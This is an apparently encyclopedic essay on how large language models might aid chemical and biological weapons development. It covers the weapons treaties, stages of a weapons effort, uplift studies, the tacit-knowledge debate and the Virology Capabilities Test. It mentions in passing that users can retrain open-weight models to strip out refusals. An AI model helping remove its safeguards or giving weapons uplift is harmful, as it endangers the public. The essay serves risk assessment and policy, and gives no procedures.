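# Generative AI and chemical and biological warfare: risks and possible military uses of large language models

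## What chemical and biological weapons are, and what language models do

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. LLMs may help people or states to make chemical and biological weapons, and armed forces may use them for defence, intelligence and planning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little or no laboratory training to develop such weapons.

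### The weapons and the two treaties

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly, according to the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty). The definition covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances from which people make them, as well as munitions designed to release those chemicals and equipment designed for use with the munitions. Each of these counts as a chemical weapon by itself, even when stored separately. A toxic chemical is one that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently by interfering chemically with the workings of the body.

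That definition covers any poison developed as a weapon, even one that nobody has made before, whether a chemist or a computer proposed it. The treaty also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these determine what states must declare and open to inspection, not what is banned.

Much of ordinary industry uses toxic chemicals, so whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains this rule, the "general purpose criterion": a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder develops, produces, stockpiles or uses it for a purpose that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas to control a riot, but an army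 may not use it as a method of warfare. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose, so a laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a small sample of a toxic chemical but not a warehouse full of it.

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill humans, animals or plants. Some of these organisms pass from person to person, so the harm can spread far beyond the place of attack. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, explains in *Biological Weapons Convention* that this was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".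 The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. Members must enforce the ban on their own territory and must not help anyone else acquire such weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention differ in how they treat use and in how they are enforced. The chemical treaty's full title lists use among the things it prohibits. The biological treaty's title omits it because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited use, though the treaty's members later agreed that use would violate it anyway, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared chemical sites. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, but a member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

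Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisonous chemicals that living organisms produce. They meet the chemical treaty's definition because they are poisonous chemicals, and the biological treaty explicitly includes toxins. Chemists can also make many toxins without the organism, but both treaties apply however a toxin is made.

Both treaties allow states to develop defences such as detectors, protective clothing, vaccines and treatments. This work sometimes requires small amounts of the real agent, and the chemical treaty provides for a small production facility for such purposes. Much of the relevant knowledge is therefore dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. The same difficulty arises in computing, where a question about how a poison damages the lungs could come from a doctor, a mask designer or an attacker, and the wording alone may not show which. States wrote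 these rules with materials and equipment in mind, and are still working out how to apply them to software.

### The stages of a weapons effort

Having a dangerous substance is far from having a working weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes the biological route as a chain that runs from a malicious intention to an idea, then to biological data, a live organism, testing and release. Chemical weapons follow a similar course, with chemical synthesis instead of growth. Broadly, both kinds pass through five stages.

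| Stage | What happens | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person, group or government decides to cause harm | Lack of motive, moral restraint, fear of the consequences |
| Planning | The group chooses an approach and works out what it needs | Information and the judgement to use it |
| Materials | It obtains supplies and equipment | Legal controls, suppliers' checks, money |
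| Production | It makes the agent in sufficient quantity and quality | Practical skill and facilities, and partly information |
| Delivery | It turns the agent into something that reaches a target | Engineering and testing, and partly information |

A lack of information is the main obstacle only at the planning stage, and even there much of the information is public. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a survey of AI in chemistry, describes an early OpenAI study in which a lack of laboratory access and expertise in the field limited people more than a lack of information did. The survey adds that governments tightly regulate precursors for some chemical weapons, an obstacle that written information does not remove.

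Production requires a different kind of information, however. When an experiment fails, the person at the bench needs to know what went wrong, and they cannot learn that from a general account of the subject. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, distinguishes between these two kinds of help. He argues that a model that breaks a production process into steps probably adds little, because books and websites already do that. A model that diagnoses a particular fault from a user's description or photographs would be more like a technical adviser. Stewart considered it an open question whether a model could pass on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to put into words. The University of Cambridge's engineering biology centre similarly says that the value of AI depends on the stage, on what the people involved can already do, and on their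 "absorptive capacity", their ability to put new knowledge to work.

### How a language model learns, and why it can be fluent and wrong

Training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each stretch of text, the model calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. *Large Language Models and International Security*, Ioana Puscas's 2024 primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of a sentence that begins "United Nations is an". A trained model gives a high probability to "international organization" and a low one to most other endings.

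The training program then compares the prediction with the token that came next. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. Training reduces the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The process repeats over an enormous body of text. One open dataset released in 2023 held 30 trillion tokens, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

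A language model learns facts about chemistry from its training text, without anyone writing them into the program. Training adjusts the network to predict the next word more accurately, and a network that has captured some chemistry will predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that has captured only grammar. The model learns dangerous knowledge in the same way as useful knowledge, unless developers filter it out of the text beforehand.

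This first stage, pre-training, yields a base model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. They also ask people to rank its answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and use its scores to adjust the first. For mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers directly. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has improved their work on scientific problems. Developers also use this later training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this does not necessarily erase what it learned in pre-training.

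The pre-training penalty measures how well a model predicts text and does not separately test whether the text is true. A false instruction in the style of a laboratory manual can be as plausible a piece of text as a correct one. Models therefore sometimes make false statements in confident, fluent prose, an error researchers call hallucination. Puscas treats it as an intrinsic limitation that neither larger models nor access to outside documents can wholly remove. Hallucination has become less common since 2024, but by early 2026 systems still often made mistakes on complex tasks. A plausible error can ruin an attacker's work, particularly if the attacker lacks the training to notice it, but it can also mislead an officer who relies on a model's summary of a chemical threat.

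### Chatbots, AI agents, open weights and biological design tools

People can use the same language model in several forms. The simplest is a chatbot, which answers questions in text, and the user carries out any further action. A company can add other components around the model, including classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that combines models such as GPT-5 with an interface, web access and filters.

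An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps by itself. It can search the web, write and run a program, and use the result to choose its next step. The user gives it a goal instead of asking a series of questions, as they would with a chatbot. This saves labour but gives people fewer chances to catch an error before it has consequences.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. Users can retrain the model, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. At the start of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. An ability that first appears in a closed model with safeguards may therefore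 soon appear in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

A biological design tool is trained instead on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and it predicts or designs biological molecules. Some of these tools estimate the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, while others propose new sequences. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024) draws the same distinction between predictive and generative AI. Chemists have similar models for small molecules. The output is usually a structure, a score or a string of letters, which means little to a layperson. Many designs don't work as intended, so researchers test them in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, to find out which ones do.

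Language models and design tools therefore raise different worries. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described language models as a risk of diffusion, because they give more people access to biological knowledge and problem-solving, and design tools as a risk of amplification, because they may extend what skilled people can do.

AI agents weaken that division. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, says that many design tools require expertise in both biology and computing, because the user has to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs, often write custom code and interpret the results. An AI agent might do part of this for someone who cannot. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested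 seven AI agents and found that they could choose tools and start using them. This falls well short of producing a harmful design that works, and the researchers recommended testing design ability separately.

### Uplift

Whether a model can discuss a dangerous subject matters less than whether people achieve more with it than they would have without it. The usual word for that improvement is uplift: how much better people do a task with a model than with the internet and other existing resources alone. As a ratio,

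uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with existing resources.

Suppose 5% of people complete a task with existing resources and 10% complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. An uplift of 1 would mean the model made no difference, and an uplift below 1 would mean it made people less likely to complete the task.

Uplift compares how well people do with a model to how well they do without it. The baseline is easy to neglect, but a trial in which everybody has the model cannot measure uplift. Peppin and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the same comparison, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Once an older model is freely available, it becomes one of those existing tools, and a new model may then show little uplift over it, even though small increases across successive models can add up to a large one.

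A ratio also does not show the starting chance of success. Doubling a very small chance still leaves a very small chance, and if nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. This matters because a weapons effort has several stages, each dependent on the ones before it. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of completing each stage after completing the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole effort is their product, and the overall uplift is the product of the uplifts at each stage. A model that doubles the chance of success at planning and changes nothing afterwards therefore doubles the overall chance, however small that chance is.

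In practice, a model's help with planning may also affect success at later stages. People who could not have completed the planning without a model may do worse in the laboratory than people who could, which would lower the success rate at production and make the overall uplift smaller than the planning result suggests. The overall uplift could also be larger, if the same model helps at every stage. A high uplift on a written plan is therefore weak evidence of the uplift in producing a finished weapon.

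### Who might gain

Novices have worried AI companies most visibly. They have little or no laboratory training and would need help at almost every stage, but there are so many of them that even a low success rate could matter. Trained specialists already know how to work in a laboratory, but they may lack time, expertise in a neighbouring field, or colleagues they can trust with a secret. State programmes have staff, money and facilities, and a government can present offensive research as the protective work that the treaties permit.

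AI companies use slightly different categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets one threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Only some of those people would count as novices. Another threshold covers a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. An earlier version of the policy also named moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI distinguishes "novice uplift" from "expert enhancement", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

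There are four main views on who gains from language models, and how much. Some analysts, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argue that the need for skill, materials and organisation still stops attackers, and that better access to information does little to change this. In contrast, the biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that models now offer parts of an expert's judgement cheaply and on demand, and so already help people who could not have managed alone. Other analysts expect states and trained specialists to gain the most, because they have the laboratories and the experience to act on what a model gives them. A fourth group argues that armed forces should use language models themselves to detect threats sooner, plan better and protect their troops and civilians.

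## The view that skill, materials and organisation still stop attackers

People who doubt that language models add much to the danger point to the history of weapons programmes. They argue that most of the programmes that failed had enough information, including scientific papers, and often had money and equipment too, but had too few people with the right practical skills and no organisation in which those people could learn from one another.

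The best-known advocate of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who worked with a colleague to interview former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, technicians and managers. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says people believe bioweapons are easy to make because they wrongly compare them with nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so analysts judge nuclear programmes by their access to materials. They applied the same test to biology, where most of the equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly, and concluded that almost anyone could succeed. Few working experts remained to correct them, since the United States ended its bioweapons programme in 1969.

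Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He replied that of course they could. She asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or someone else they would need. By the end he had decided it was not so simple. Her American interviewees changed their minds in the same way.

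### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people have not managed to put into words, so written procedures leave it out. Biologists sometimes say that their cells look happy, for example, but cannot explain to a newcomer what they are seeing. Olvera's 2026 essay *Tacit Knowledge*, based on interviews with laboratory biologists, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn beside someone who already knows how.

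Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrates the importance of practical skill with an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the figures. A visitor from the former Soviet Union later showed a British laboratory the technique, which was to hang the sapphire from a greased thread. Human skin oil worked better than animal grease. The British team still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

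People can put some tacit knowledge into words, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts, and a language model trained on those words could repeat them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* she objects to treating all tacit knowledge as if it could be written down. Individuals have personal skills that they may not know they have. Teams have communal knowledge, which tends to vanish when the team splits up. No member holds all of it, so nobody could dictate it to a machine. Organisations also have habits of working that help or hinder learning.

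Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons programmes at Arizona State University, found a similar difficulty in civilian science. She examined a New York laboratory that made poliovirus artificially in the early 2000s, and found that much depended on one preparatory task that students learn in ordinary courses. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year in New York learning the task and succeeded there, but he could not repeat it back in Belgium, perhaps because the local water was different.

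Sceptics argue that a language model's help is limited because its written instructions do not give the reader practical skill, and a novice may not spot its errors. Experts can judge the advice better, but they too have to test it in the laboratory.

A reader who had worked with DNA disagreed, replying to Olvera that most of these tasks need only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry. That is one person's comment, but the sceptics' examples are also anecdotes, chosen because something went wrong. They show that some steps are hard to teach in writing, but not how common those steps are.

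### What the Soviet programme needed

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have run biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet programme, by far the largest, employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. From the 1970s, much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the state presented as a civilian biotechnology enterprise.

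Even in state weapons programmes, people learned slowly. Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, opened in the 1970s with excellent virologists and a famous smallpox specialist as director. They had never worked on weapons, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea that they spent five years learning how, with teachers from another Soviet weapons facility. The American programme had no such teachers at the start, and its veterans told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

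The Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce a weapon that another institute had already designed, even though that institute had sent samples and extensive written procedures. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to their own plant, and the weapon they made differed from the original.

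Stepnogorsk is the sceptics' best case, because its staff had fuller instructions than any member of the public could find and the instructions were not enough. But the plant was trying to supply an army, and a person who wanted to hurt a few dozen people would not need to match its output. The staff also needed colleagues to answer questions, which a document cannot do, and the case does not show how far a language model might have replaced those colleagues.

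Secrecy slows learning further. People acquire tacit skills by working and talking together, but leaders of covert programmes keep staff apart so that nobody can betray too much. They also tend to prefer loyal staff to competent ones. Iraq replaced capable scientists with trusted ones, and a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme. Export controls push buyers towards whichever suppliers will deal with them, so the equipment they get may not fit together or suit the work. Libya obtained uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a black-market network but left them in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them.

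### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect in Japan, is the standard example of a private group with money and trained staff. Olvera estimates that it had about $1 billion and says its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Crude delivery limited the casualties, according to Nicolò Miotto in the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024).

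The sect's biological weapons failed completely. Bleek describes the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* as the most extensive non-state one yet discovered. In one attack, members sprayed what they thought was a deadly agent from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody. Their lead biologist could grow an organism but did not know how to make a lethal weapon from it.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) studied the cult's chemical and biological programmes with the help of insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained why the two programmes' results differed when he presented the first edition, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas in chemistry a person with suitable training can follow a recipe. If he was right, the need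 for tacit knowledge protects the public less well against chemical weapons than against biological ones.

Aum is also a weaker test of the argument than its budget suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that the people in its biological programme had no expertise suited to the agents they chose, so we cannot infer from its failure how a rich group with suitable experts would do. Bleek adds that repeated failure did not deter the sect. A group that persistent might have gained a good deal from an adviser who could explain its mistakes, provided its members had the skill to correct them.

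The evidence from later cases is mixed. Miotto reports that Islamic State carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017 but caused relatively few casualties, largely because few of its members had advanced technical knowledge. He also describes a 2018 plot in Cologne in which online tutorials were enough for someone with no previous expertise to produce a toxin. Information seems to have made the difference in that case, though a small quantity of poison is far from a weapon that could kill thousands.

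### The quarrel with the early AI studies

In a 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues raised similar doubts about research on AI. They found few sound threat models, meaning accounts of how a language model's help would lead to physical harm, and little proper testing of them.

In a 2023 exercise, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group used the internet without a chatbot, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped.

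Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, then added the missing comparison by dividing 45 people into teams and randomly giving some teams only the internet and others the internet plus a language model. The two sets of teams wrote plans of similar quality. OpenAI ran a larger study with 100 people, half of them biology PhDs, and found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully publish its methods. The contractor Gryphon Scientific took part in all three of these studies.

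All of this work covered only information and planning. Peppin and colleagues found no study linking a model's help with information to success at any later stage, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for those stages. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

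The review's criticism of the missing comparison is sound, but its conclusion goes further than the evidence. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so "no statistically significant uplift" among 45 people does not mean there was no uplift. The review also says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, yet its own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

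The models in those studies are now out of date. Peppin and colleagues discussed newer reasoning models in the version they published in June 2025, and kept the same conclusion. By then, AI companies had begun to change their own assessments. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. The next month Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 had done 2.53 times as well on relevant tasks, and it tightened its safeguards.

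*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a US State Department-sponsored article published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024, criticises the headlines of the time. Some of its evidence is dated, such as the July 2023 judgement by British intelligence experts that AI was the equal of an extremely junior analyst. Its main argument depends less on how capable AI is. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so every stage of bioweapons work involves long trial and error. If this were easy, the article argues, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. It calls for structured assessments of AI and warns that a fixation on one technology can draw attention away from other dangers.

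### What sceptics have said since 2025

Vogel maintains her position in *AI and bio threat assessments*, written after July 2025. She grants that AI could become a concern for weapons development but says the possibility "remains distant". Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025 that the effect of AI on novices and people with moderate skill was "untested and unproven". They knew of no public study that had tested a model's advice in practice. Laboratory trials have since begun to fill that gap.

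Cross and Carus also argue that most governments have avoided biological weapons chiefly because the weapons have little military use. A contagious disease is hard to aim and may spread back to the country that released it. Only Japan, in its war against China, has used biological weapons on a large scale, and according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, even Biopreparat's weapons were never used operationally. Better software does not make a government want a weapon it considers useless. The argument applies less well to secret assassination or sabotage, which Cross and Carus regard as the more likely uses, and it does not apply to a sect that wants to end the world.

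In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera extends the point to terrorists. Guns, bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable than disease, and a model that helps with planning also helps with those. An attacker may therefore still choose a bomb.

*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026), the most recent statement of the sceptical view, argues that imagined AI-enabled plagues dominate discussion while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the US government closes the offices that dealt with such threats. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the worries about AI "may be valid", but want officials to keep existing weapons as the priority in planning until someone produces a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept. They cite no tests of current models, so their article is better evidence about the neglect of known dangers than about the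 size of the danger from AI.

### How much can the rarity of attacks prove?

Olvera counts the 2001 anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Few states have had biological weapons programmes, and fewer have used the weapons. Sceptics rightly treat this record as evidence of strong barriers, but it does little to show which barriers matter most.

Attacks could be rare because the weapons are too hard to make, because hardly anyone wants them, or because the people who want them are seldom the people who could make them. These explanations fit the past equally well but lead to different forecasts. AI changes little if few people want such weapons, but if motive and skill rarely meet in one person, it could change a great deal by giving skill to people who already have the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief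 executive, Dario Amodei, making that argument, but adds that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

Estimates of how many people already have the skill vary widely. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Because expert estimates differ a hundredfold, the claim that skill is scarce still lacks reliable measurements to support it.

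The record is also incomplete. Cross and Carus say that the number of states suspected of having programmes is historically low, but that count is unreliable and so only modestly reassuring. They also say that Western intelligence missed the extent of Japan's programme and grossly underestimated the Soviet one, and that small covert programmes are largely undetectable.

A long period without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker does not rule out a large rise in the risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These are rough estimates based on past cases and expert judgement.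 With a risk of 0.15% a year, the chance of 25 years without such an epidemic is 0.9985²⁵, or about 96%. With a risk of 1.0%, it is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. Twenty-five years without one would therefore be likely at either level of risk, and almost all of the record so far comes from years in which no attacker had a capable language model.

Sceptics reply that they have studied why particular programmes failed, not just counted attacks. They argue that chatbots do not remove the causes they found, such as missing skills, secrecy and unsuitable equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that since the 1980s experts have predicted that one technology after another, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would make biological weapons easy to acquire. She does not rule out that AI could help, but she wants to know at which stage, for whom and by how much, and she concedes that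 even 10% would be a lot.

That reply works well against the claim that AI has already removed the barriers, but it is weaker as a forecast because AI might come to supply the skill itself. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments already rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The sceptics themselves disagree about the longer term. When an interviewer suggested a machine that could look at a dish of cells and report whether they were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that anyone could build such judgement into a device. But even the most sceptical of Olvera's interviewees expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise much easier to pass on.

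## The view that language models already help untrained attackers

The worry that language models could help novices carry out attacks goes back to a 2023 student exercise that had no comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which was done in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course called "Safeguarding the Future". Biosecurity researchers have since looked for better evidence.

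People who hold this view argue that sceptics overrate the practical skill an attacker needs, and that models can supply much of the judgement that a beginner used to get only from an experienced colleague. If both claims are right, someone who practises for a few months with a model's help could get further than they could have alone, even if a chatbot cannot turn every user into a weapons scientist.

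### Success without a teacher

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, start from a weakness they see in safety assessments. An assessor might find that a model gives accurate instructions for a dangerous procedure, but rate the model as safe because a reader without tacit knowledge supposedly could not follow them. If that assumption is wrong, the assessment creates "a false sense of security" and an attack becomes more likely.

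Brent and McKelvey check that assumption against the case of a self-taught attacker, a Norwegian ultranationalist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. He carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive, and he should have failed if such work always required an apprenticeship. They also look at past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, a subject in which sceptics say much of the knowledge is never written down.

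They use these examples to identify "elements of success", the things a person has to get right in any technical project with a definite goal. Their central claim is that a language model can describe these elements in words. A novice could then have the model explain each element when it came up, instead of learning them slowly from an expert in person.

Brent and McKelvey then asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on a biological task that the researchers consider representative of work with dangerous viruses. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Newer models are much more capable.

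Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that follow the structure of a real task and test whether a model can guide a user through each element of success. Developers could use the results to train a model not to give dangerous help before they release it. They doubt that this would be enough by itself.

The Norwegian case refutes the strong claim that nobody can do difficult chemistry without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about biology, for the reason Richard Danzig gave when he compared Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes. Another reason is that an explosive does not change or die if its maker leaves it overnight.

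The case also poses a problem for anyone who uses it to show that AI is dangerous, because the bomber succeeded in 2011 without a language model. Someone that determined may need little help, so the uplift for him might have been small. Models would matter more for less patient or less able people who would otherwise have given up, and one man's success doesn't show how many such people there are.

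A different limitation of the conversations with the three models is that Brent and McKelvey judged the advice as experts, who fill gaps in an answer with years of background knowledge. Testing whether a beginner could act on the same advice requires laboratory trials with human participants.

### How much laboratory skill is enough?

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge a more central part of the sceptics' argument. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among the essay's contributors. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling basic equipment to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before, and that treating all of these as one barrier makes it look higher than it is.

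They arrange the skills by how long a person takes to learn them.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

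Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these, expert judgement, is a real barrier for novices, who would need years of practice and a mentor to acquire it. They say that most of the academic literature on tacit knowledge is about such judgement. But they argue that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so an attacker may not need expert judgement.

Proponents of this view argue that ordinary people can learn the basics, and point to the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Good training material is easy to find, and many procedures still work when the user makes mistakes.

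These figures show that basic competence is common, but they are weaker evidence about people learning alone. Biology students have teachers, a working laboratory and classmates who have just made the same mistakes, and most competition teams have mentors. The estimate for learning without supervision matters most for a lone novice, and it is based on the contributors' own experience.

This view also fits poorly with one of the sceptics' cases. Kathleen Vogel describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year on one routine student task and still could not repeat it at home. That may have been bad luck, and Jia and colleagues could reasonably reply that hundreds of thousands of people manage routine laboratory work every year without becoming the subject of a case study. Neither side has data on how often beginners fail at the particular steps an attacker would need.

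The essay's argument depends most on the claim that the simplest misuse needs only basic skills. This claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a full public proof would be close to a guide. Readers have to decide how far to trust the judgement of people who have done similar work for legitimate purposes. The sceptics' interviewees had also done such work, some of them in weapons programmes, and they came to the opposite conclusion.

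The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different attackers. The sceptics mainly cite programmes that had to supply armies, whereas SecureBio considers someone who wants to cause harm by the easiest means available.

The essay is about skill and leaves AI to a sequel. Taken alone, it suggests that models add little for the easiest techniques in its table, since a novice could learn those from existing courses and videos. Any large uplift would have to come with the harder ones, when something fails and a beginner does not know why. A model that could diagnose the fault would replace some of the years of experience that the novice lacks.

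### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known attempt to measure that kind of judgement is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that SecureBio helped to build and that Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. Many include a picture, such as a photograph of an experimental result, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The designers wanted questions that a person could not answer by looking up a fact.

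The researchers then tested virologists for comparison. An expert on one family of viruses may know little about another, so they gave each virologist questions that matched his or her specialties. Even with internet access, the virologists answered only 22.1% of the questions correctly on average.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. When the researchers compared o3 with each expert on only the questions that expert had answered, it outscored 94% of the experts.

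This result changed the argument because it concerned troubleshooting, which sceptics had said a chatbot could not offer. A model that identifies the cause of a failed experiment from a picture more often than a specialist does is close to the technical adviser that Stewart described in 2024.

But the experts' low score is odd, because they were working virologists who do successful research, and they still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong in their own fields. So a person can evidently do virology without being able to answer most of the test. A virologist who does not know why an experiment failed can repeat it, change one thing at a time or ask a colleague. The test measures one way of solving such problems, and the model's higher score does not mean that the model, or a novice who consults it, would do better than the experts in a laboratory.

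A novice also has to ask the right question. In the test, someone who understood what mattered prepared a clear description of the problem and a suitable picture. A beginner may photograph the wrong thing, leave out the detail that explains the failure, or not notice that anything has failed. Current models can ask follow-up questions, which helps when a description is incomplete but not when the user never reports the problem.

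The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which preceded the 2026 assessment, found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for novices as well as experts. It noted that AI had become substantially better at tests of weapons expertise since May 2024, but called the real-world effect unclear, partly because governments and companies keep key evidence secret and the most direct tests would be too dangerous or illegal.

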